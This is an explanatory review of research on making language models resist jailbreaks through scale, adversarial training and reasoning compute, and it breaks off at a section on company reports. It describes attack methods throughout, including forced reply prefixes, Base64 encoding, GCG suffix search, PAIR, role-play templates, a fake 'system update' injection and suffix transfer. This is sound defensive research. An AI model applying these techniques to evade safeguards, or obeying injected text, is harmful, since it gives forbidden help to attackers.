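# Reasoning compute, model size and adversarial training as ways to make language models resist jailbreaks

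## What are the three ways to make a model harder to jailbreak, and how is success measured?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give help that its rules forbid. Companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and users have looked for ways around these refusals since ChatGPT was released. An attacker can order the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's", because a refusal would not follow naturally from those words. The attacker can also write the request in Base64, a code that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested both kinds of attack on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were then among the strongest models available. The paper's new attacks succeeded on all 32 forbidden requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests,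 even though earlier safety work had targeted those requests.

Jailbreaks are the language-model version of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail. Researchers first found such inputs for image classifiers, where a change too slight for a person to notice could turn a correct label into a wrong one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still calls them a "foundational and unsolved problem". An attack on an image classifier causes a mistake, whereas a jailbreak, as Wei and colleagues point out, draws out something the model is able to do.

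A developer who wants the model itself to resist jailbreaks can make it larger, train it on attacks, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs can be used alongside any of these. Comparing the three methods requires measuring resistance, which is harder than it looks.

### Measuring resistance

Ordinary testing is a poor guide to jailbreak resistance because it samples typical inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. That failure rate would be excellent for most software, but an attacker can search for an input that fails, then reuse and share it. Jailbreak resistance therefore depends on the worst case, which is how the model behaves on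 the most damaging input an attacker can find.

A test in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) shows the parts of such an attack. The prompt tells one of OpenAI's models to ignore everything between two marks, then asks "What is 74 + 98?" after the closing mark. The attacker may write anything between the marks except the closing mark itself, and wins if the model answers 42 instead of 172. One attack text was a fake system update saying that an error had temporarily fixed all answers at 42. The test is harmless, so it is not strictly a jailbreak, but it has the same structure (a rule, some text from an attacker, and an output that the rule excludes), and it is clear whether the attack worked.

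The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked examples, on which the attacker gets the wanted output. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) includes only examples that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that it doesn't count mistakes the model was already making as successful attacks.

A rate means little unless we know what the attacker could see and do. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would make the output they want more likely. Zaremba and colleagues used this access to put "soft tokens" between the marks, which are strings of numbers, optimised by gradient descent, that the model processes in place of words. Someone using a chatbot through a website has black-box access and sees only the outputs.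 Carlini and colleagues add that in either case a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak. A model that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

Attacks can also be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack uses the same text against every model. In the arithmetic exercise, one such attack filled the marked span with a long run of solved problems, each ending in 42. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. Zaremba and colleagues had a second language model write an attack, read how the target responded, and try again, up to 25 times.

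A new defence often stops older attacks, if only because attackers tuned them against something else. Carlini and colleagues concluded that testing against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility", and results with language models support this. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with strong adaptive methods, which are tailored to the defence, and found none of them robust. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack.

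A successful adaptive attack shows that a model is vulnerable, but even when a good one fails, a better attack may still exist. A low attack success rate therefore reflects only the attacks that somebody tried. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the measured robustness is an upper bound on the true worst-case robustness.

Measurements of jailbreak success can also mislead if they ignore the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 forbidden requests to the older model Llama 2-7B, 100 times each, in their original wording, with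 no jailbreak. For half of the requests, a language model acting as judge rated at least one answer as harmful help. A tester who sent one of these requests once and got a refusal would have missed this.

The reported success rate also depends on the judge. No simple rule can determine whether a free-form answer gives forbidden help, so researchers use keyword lists or other models to decide. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The same attacks on the same models scored 96.0% under a judge that looks for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% under a language model that rates how specific and convincing the answer is. On one of the target models, 31 of 50 final responses had only translated the request back into English.

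Comparisons of attack success rates are often flawed because the rates measure different things, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with an example from medicine. It would be wrong to call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate beats the old treatment's three-year rate. A fair comparison of defences uses the same requests, attacker's budget and judge, and the judge must also track what people mean by harm. Average success rates also don't show whether an attacker has a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across most forbidden requests. Such an attacker is much more dangerous than one who must start afresh with each request.

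### The three levers

Model scale is the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers set during training), together with the pretraining compute that usually grows with it. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the error by about 0.95, if data is not the bottleneck. The law does not cover attacks, but the hope is that a model that is better at everything else will also be harder to fool.

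Kaplan and colleagues also set out the standard rules for cost. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, since it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. That makes $6N$ per training token, and for a training set of $D$ tokens:

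$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{run}} \approx 2N \text{ per token.}$$

By these rules, a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train and $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per token to run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the training rule, with $N$ as the number of active parameters, those that take part in processing a given token. The rules leave out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra compute equals the $2N$ term at a length of about 49,000 tokens in a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries. It can therefore be ignored for short chats but not for very long reasoning.

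Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it behaves correctly on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average. In the slightly more general notation that Zaremba and colleagues use for language models, the objective is

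$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds, for each input $x$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$, the transformation $t$ that makes the model $f_\theta$ do worst without changing the correct answer. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ until the model gets even those worst cases right. In practice, developers alternate between the two. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples.

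The developer's list of anticipated attacks enters the objective as $\mathcal{T}$, the set of transformations that the attacker may use. An objective near zero guarantees that no attack in $\mathcal{T}$ fools the model, though in practice the inner search is only approximate. The objective does not measure robustness to attacks outside $\mathcal{T}$. For images, Mądry and colleagues adopted a natural choice of $\mathcal{T}$, which contains every change that alters no pixel's value by more than a small fixed amount. Language has no such natural boundary. In the arithmetic exercise, $\mathcal{T}$ would have to contain every text that anyone might write between the marks.

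Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model does after the input arrives. A reasoning model uses it to write out its working, often at length, before answering. Reasoning effort is how much of this thinking a user or developer allows or asks for. By the $2N$ rule, ten times as many tokens take about ten times as much compute, or more once the text is long. On ordinary tasks, extra thinking can substitute for model size. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that, on problems where a small model already had some success, extra inference compute let it outperform a model 14 times larger at equal total compute. Zaremba and colleagues asked whether extra inference compute also makes models more resistant to attack.

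The three methods add costs at different stages. A larger model costs more to train and more to run for every token it processes. Adversarial training raises the cost of training but leaves the cost of running the model about the same. More reasoning raises the cost only of the answers that use it, so a developer can increase it where the stakes are high.

### The attacks nobody has listed

Developers can only train against attacks that they know about or can generate, and attackers keep finding others. Zaremba and colleagues compare this to a game of "whack-a-mole". Wei and colleagues offered an explanation for why new attacks keep appearing. Pretraining covers such a wide range of text that a large model learns to follow instructions written in Base64. Safety training covers far less, and probably includes no refusals of requests in Base64. Such a request is out of distribution for the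 safety training, meaning unlike the data in it, but the model can still understand it and so answers instead of refusing. Training on Base64 would fix that weakness, but the model could still be attacked using Morse code, Pig Latin or encodings that nobody has tried yet.

Patching known attacks one at a time may not even protect a model against combinations of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

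A defense that doesn't require predicting attacks would therefore be valuable. Increasing model size is one candidate, since developers can add parameters without foreseeing specific attacks such as Base64 encoding. Wei and colleagues doubted that size would be enough, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to miss, and because size doesn't change the training objective, which creates the conflict between being helpful and refusing. The other candidate is inference compute. A model that first works out what request a strange input contains, and then checks that request against its rules, might refuse an attack it wasn't trained on.

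That last step assumes that the rules give a clear answer. A specification is the set of rules for what a model should do, refuse or ignore. In the arithmetic exercise, it fits into one sentence at the top of the prompt. Rules about dangerous information are rarely that clear, and thinking longer doesn't make up for a missing rule.

Does size alone make a model harder to attack, and does adversarial training protect against attacks it didn't include? Can longer reasoning free developers from having to anticipate attacks, or does it help only where the rules are clear? Can these methods replace one another, or do they work only in combination, and how much resistance does each add for the same compute? Go programs offer a test outside language, because they play far better than people and their inference compute is easy to count in visits, the positions a program's search examines before each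 move. There are also theorems on whether robustness requires more parameters and whether computing after the input arrives can provably help. In practice, how well can any of these methods hold off people who intend harm and are free to keep trying?

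## Are larger models harder to attack if nothing else changes?

Larger models are sometimes harder to attack, but not reliably. The effect of size is hard to isolate, partly because real chatbots that differ in size usually differ in safety training too. Howe and colleagues came closest to isolating it, because most of the models they attacked had no safety training.

### Models without safety training

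Howe and colleagues worked with two families of open models. Pythia is a research family of ten models, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of public text. Qwen2.5 is a stronger and less transparent commercial family. The team replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the resulting classifier on 20,000 examples of a single task. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia and from 0.5 billion to 14 billion for Qwen2.5.

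Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks. The model had to decide whether an email is junk (Spam), whether a film review is positive (IMDB), which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful (Helpful) or less harmful (Harmless), whether two strings are identical (PasswordMatch), and which of two words is longer (WordLength). The seventh task, StrongREJECT, is closer to a real jailbreak. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 receive harmful requests, and GPT-4o judges whether they answered.

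All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the input. The weakest, RandomToken, appends ten random tokens and keeps drawing new sets until the model errs or the budget runs out. BEAST builds a suffix of 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the seven most promising candidates at each step. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the strongest and needs white-box access. It uses gradients to list single-token changes that would push the model towards the wrong answer, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

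Counting only examples that the model got right before the attack matters most for small models. The smallest Pythia model gets as many as 14% of the film reviews wrong without an attack, compared with less than 5% for the largest. The rule works less well on Helpful, where both models are right only about 61% of the time. That is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so many of the remaining "correct" answers must be lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

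On IMDB, size seems to help a great deal. GCG succeeds almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeds more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter one. On WordLength, larger models are no more robust, although the largest is clearly better at the task itself (96% correct, against 88% for the smallest). The effect of size also varies by task for the Qwen2.5 classifiers. Larger ones were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, no more robust on Spam, and not obviously more robust on Helpful.

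Larger models lose their advantage against attacks when the task is to say which of two words is longer, which suggests that parameters alone don't protect a model. There is a theorem that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters, but it doesn't imply that a model with many parameters will be smooth.

### Size or safety training?

StrongREJECT is the exception, with each larger Qwen2.5 model resisting GCG better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had undergone but the classifiers had not. In their adversarial training experiments, larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness, so the same safety training could plausibly make a larger model more robust than a smaller one.

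Their own data can't settle the matter, because StrongREJECT also differs from the other tasks in asking for free-form answers and relying on a judge. There is also no obvious control, since a model that hasn't been trained to refuse will refuse very little, which leaves the attacker little to break. For jailbreaks, it is more useful to ask how size changes what safety training achieves. Refusal rates before any attack suggest that it achieves more in larger models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model refused about 56% of the plain requests, and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98%. The smaller model probably refused many of those requests by a narrow margin, so discarding the requests it answered still leaves the ones it nearly answered.

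An older experiment varied size and training together. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models behave badly (red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model
- the same model with a prompt full of examples of good behaviour
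- a version that drafted 16 replies and kept those that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high ratings from that scoring model

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three showed a flat trend, as the safety-training explanation predicts. However, this trend appears in harmlessness scores from the kind of model that the RLHF versions were trained to get high scores from, so the larger ones may simply have been better at earning them. When the crowdworkers rated their own success, no version showed a clear trend with size. Those ratings don't refute the trend, because they are noisy: people who reviewed the transcripts often disagreed about which attacks had worked.

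Holding size constant gives cleaner evidence. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Tulu3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four successive stages of its training. They also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 at three sizes. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and a set of templates such as role-play and Base64. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

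| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| after imitating example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| after learning from preferred answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |

The later stages of Tulu3's training raised the success rate of the jailbreak templates from 50% to 90% without changing the number of parameters. Using a Qwen2.5 model with fourteen times as many parameters lowered the templates' success rate from 99% to 94%. Increasing model size helped more against GCG, but an attacker can use the templates instead, which take less compute and don't require access to the weights.

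*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) reports a much larger effect of size. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. The wrapped requests succeeded 70.8% of the time against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 51.2% against the 7-billion model and 12.6% against the 72-billion one. The success rate fell similarly with size in Llama, Meta's family of open models.

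However, the larger models had most of that advantage before the jailbreak. On plain requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave harmful help 11.8% of the time and the largest 1.8%. Wrapping the request in the jailbreak multiplied the attacker's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by between about 6 and 18 for all twelve models, with only weak evidence that the increase was larger for small models.

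Pal's comparison also has confounds. The small models ran locally in a compressed form, while the large ones ran on commercial services with different sampling settings. The small and large Llama models also came from different generations. Pal tried each wrapped request only once, whereas the attacker in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study had ten tries. If tries were independent, a 12.6% success rate per try would give about a 74% chance of at least one success in ten. Real tries aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, but the difference in tries helps to explain why size looks so much more protective in Pal's results.

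In other tests, vulnerability doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. *JailBound* (2026) found that middle-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families: the 14-billion Qwen2.5, the 9-billion Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion Gemma model. One possible reason is that very small models are too weak to misbehave usefully. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which tested models that carry out tasks with tools, hidden instructions succeeded against the 0.6-billion Qwen3 model only 0.1% of the time, but that model also completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks. Both figures rose sharply in the middle sizes. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that a model handled correctly before the attack, which corrects for incompetence that makes a model look fragile. Incompetence can still make a model look safe under this method, because a model can refuse a request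 properly and then be unable to fulfil it when the jailbreak works.

Differences between developers can have a much larger effect than size. In the small study *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 18.4% against a Llama model with 8 billion.

### Capability and robustness across models

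Developers of the strongest models rarely publish parameter counts, so studies that include those models use benchmark scores, which measure capability, instead. Capability tends to rise with size, but it also depends on data and training methods.

In an early study, more capable chat models tended to resist jailbreaks less well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) correlated the models' capability with their scores on safety tests, recoded so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The correlations for three kinds of jailbreak were −31%, −43% and −28%. Later papers sometimes cite this result with the sign reversed. The correlations are weak. With 26 models, a correlation must reach about 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the −43% does.

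On older tests, by contrast, resistance to typos, reworded sentences and deliberately tricky questions rose with capability (correlations between 46% and 82%). That difference makes sense if the older tests mostly measure whether the model understands the text, because a jailbroken model often understands the request perfectly well.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by bringing in the attacker's ability. They removed the safety training from 22 open models, set them to jailbreak 29 target models, and tested more than 600 pairs. For each harmful request the attacker had up to 25 tries. Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Stronger models made better attackers, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker.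 If $a$ and $t$ are the scores of attacker and target as fractions, the median trend for the success rate $s$ is

$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = 1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big] - 0.79, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An attacker as capable as the target would succeed on about 31% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. Against a target scoring 95%, the formula gives the red-teamer a success rate of about 11%.

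This pattern has exceptions, so it isn't a law about size. Four early Llama models were far harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out when fitting the overall trend. They suggest the cause was unusually heavy safety training, which also led the Llama 2 models to refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the same trend as other companies' models. Ideally, the formula would include the compute spent on safety training as well as capability, but companies rarely disclose that figure.

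Those outliers may also help reconcile the two studies. Ren and colleagues' models included Llama 2, which was heavily guarded and not very capable. The most capable model in their published sample, by their score, was a Mixtral model, from a family that jailbreak researchers had favoured as attackers because it had so little safety training. A handful of models like these could produce a negative correlation even if capability itself didn't weaken resistance to jailbreaks.

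The forecast about human attackers seems less reliable than the curve because it assumes that attackers' ability stays fixed. People can improve by reusing a trick that worked on an earlier request, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. They can also use language models themselves, and by the same formula, every stronger open model makes existing chatbots easier to jailbreak.

Tests with human attackers give little sign that greater capability alone makes models harder to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analysed a large public competition to attack AI agents. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better overall, but individual models showed little or no consistent relationship between capability and resistance. The British government's AI Security Institute also found that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards, according to *UK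 AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade body techUK.

### The cost of an attack and the harm it does

Attacking a larger model takes more compute, even where the model is just as likely to fail. Every attack that Howe and colleagues tried has to run the target model, and each run takes more compute as the number of parameters grows. Larger Pythia models also needed more rounds of attack before the attacks succeeded. The Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size, so the extra compute came only from running a bigger model.

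How much the extra compute deters attackers depends on whether they pay for it. Someone attacking a chatbot through its website doesn't buy the hardware, while the developer pays more to run a larger model on every query, including honest ones. The protection also varies by attack. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the compute needed to succeed on half the requests rose twentyfold for GCG but less than threefold for the templates. An attacker can avoid much of the expense by preparing the attack on a small model. Suffixes that the team optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, which is sixteen times larger.

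Success rates also don't measure how useful the answer is to the attacker, and more capable models give more useful answers when jailbroken. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, because it has to decode a cipher or keep up a role while solving the problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, most of them in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five Anthropic models they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible, partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't.

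The jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak. The extra thinking accounts for some of the difference, and benchmark questions are only a stand-in for real misuse. Still, an attacker who gets past the stronger model less often may end up with more dangerous help.

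## What does adversarial training buy, and does it carry over to new attacks?

Adversarial training makes a model much harder to attack in the ways its training covered. Protection against other attacks depends on how much they differ from the ones in training, and in experiments so far it has ranged from almost as strong to almost none.

### The training loop

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained their classifiers in repeated rounds. In each round they attacked a random sample of the training examples, added the 200 resulting adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the original clean data.

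The mixture has 200 attacked examples in the first round and 200 more in each later round, up to a limit of 800. The rest are clean, so the model keeps training on ordinary inputs. Once the pool holds more than 800 attacks, the sampling favours recent attacks and those that succeeded. The team also increased the attack's strength during training, from 8 steps of GCG to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped succeeding.

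On several tasks, GCG succeeded more than 90% of the time before this training and less than 20% of the time after five rounds. Further rounds brought its success rate below 5% for models of every size. The protection also held against GCG with 128 steps, twice as many as in training. However, for a model of fixed size, an attacker could still offset a doubling of training compute by less than doubling their own compute.

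Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer adversarial examples, but they still use more compute overall. Finding attacks and training on them both require running the model, so the compute per round grows with the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would have to finish in a tenth of the rounds to use the same compute, and the reduction in rounds was smaller than that.

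Most of the model runs go into finding the attacks. GCG tries 128 candidate changes at each step, so at 64 steps one attacked example can take more than 8,000 runs of the model, and 200 examples can take 1.6 million. Many of those runs need little compute, because the model can process the text before the suffix once and reuse the result. Even so, the search takes a lot of compute when training a large chatbot this way.

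### Attacks left out of the training

Howe and colleagues then tested the trained models against attacks that weren't used in training. Models of every size that had trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that puts its text in the same place, so they hadn't just memorised GCG's strings.

Training on random suffixes, a weak attack, helped less against GCG, a strong one. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned something simple about unexpected suffixes that did not help the larger ones.

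Moving the attack text mattered more than changing how the attacker found it. When GCG's text was 90% of the way through the prompt, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection on the Spam task, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the text was at the front, no model of any size reliably resisted it. The team ran the front-of-prompt test only once per model because it is expensive, so the details are uncertain, but the protection showed no sign of carrying over at any size.

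A person judging whether an email is junk would ignore a string of nonsense wherever it appeared. In the training data it always appeared at the end, so the objective didn't train the model to ignore it anywhere else. In the objective's notation, the set of anticipated attacks $\mathcal{T}$ contained only suffixes. The developers had to foresee where the attacker's words would go, though not the exact words or the search method. Larger models tolerated small errors in the predicted position. Much larger models might tolerate big ones, but the largest tested here had fewer than 12 billion parameters, and real jailbreaks differ from one another by far more than the position of a suffix.

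### Perturbing the model's internal numbers

One way to depend less on a list of known attacks is to train without writing any attack text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Searching for attack text is slow because words can't be changed by tiny amounts to test the effect. An attack on embeddings can follow the gradient directly, since embeddings can change by any amount. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used such attacks to train models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, and they call the method continuous adversarial training.

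For a harmful request $x$, the attack looks for a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings that makes a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ more likely. It takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon \ \text{ for each token } i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ limits how far each embedding may move. With the perturbation in place, training makes a refusal $y$ more likely and the harmful reply less likely:

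$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, where $y$ is a normal helpful answer. Without this term, a model can minimise the first term by refusing everything.

The continuous attack takes far less compute than searching for text. It needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the model to produce one attacked example, while R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffixes found by GCG, needs 2,565 forward passes. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 takes 299 times as much compute over a whole training run.

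Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) at four layers spread through the network. They reasoned that deeper layers represent text more abstractly, so one perturbation there might stand in for many wordings. Combined with embedding attacks, their method used over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

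Protection against these perturbations carries over to many attacks made of real text. In tests on 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% against one trained with continuous attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated another model's training without the perturbations, that model gained no robustness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. In a mathematical model of how language models learn from examples in their prompts, a larger perturbation during training gives a tighter bound on the damage attack text can do.

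In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, how much of the gain came from the perturbations depended on the attack. An attack that writes the opening words of the model's reply succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after extra refusal training without perturbations, and 6.8% after refusal training with them. Against PAIR, refusal training alone didn't help at all, and adding the perturbations cut the success rate from 8.9% to 3.3%.

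Those attacks turned out to be a poor sample of what attackers can do. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of training against prompts written by a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in any missing part of a text. The attacker gives it a harmful reply and has it fill in requests that would naturally come before that reply. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama3-8B after different kinds of training. "Random edits" means making many small random changes to a request until one works. The last column counts a request as broken if any of the five attacks tested succeeded.

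| Training | GCG | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Continuous plus text attacks | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts plus continuous | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Continuous training stopped random edits completely but did little against diffusion prompts. Training only on diffusion prompts had roughly the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each method covers. A perturbation stays close to a request already in the training set, while a fluent rewording, such as a change of tense or a translation, may be far from any of those requests.

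Their own method, in the last row, starts from many diffusion prompts and perturbs each of them. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, it cut the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 18%. The training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the test prompts, so this improvement isn't evidence of resistance to unforeseen attacks. In effect, the developers had added one more attack, though a very broad one, to those the model was trained against. The breadth mattered, because the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% with one generated prompt per harmful behaviour in training to 22% with sixteen.

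Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on what such training can miss. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the model's average loss under perturbation over real prompts, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over generated ones. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions), then

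$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which is hard to check. It also covers an average over the prompts that people naturally write. An attacker can pick a prompt that almost nobody would write, such as a request in an obscure code, and a low average doesn't rule out failure there.

### Training against an automated attacker

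Developers can also have a language model search for new attacks while the defender trains. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both sides. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model scores the exchange, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever side won. The attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

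In theory, this game guarantees that the defender gives no unsafe replies at a Nash equilibrium, provided that a bare refusal always scores zero and an unsafe reply scores below zero. At such an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender must therefore average at least zero, since it could get that much by refusing every time, and the attacker must already be using the prompts that hurt the defender most. If even those prompts leave the defender at zero or above, no prompt can draw out an unsafe reply.

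The guarantee covers every possible prompt, including unanticipated ones, but "safe" means only safe according to the judge. The guarantee also requires training to reach the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard. In practice, training improves the defender only against attacks that the attacker finds.

Training the attacker and defender together makes the attacker search more widely. The attacker used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks against a fixed defender, but no tactic exceeded 30% when the defender kept adapting. The resulting Qwen2.5-14B model was also more resistant to some attack methods that were absent from the training game. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, though the rate for X-Teaming, which works over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%. The training may have helped less against long conversations because the game lasts a single exchange.

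### What companies have reported

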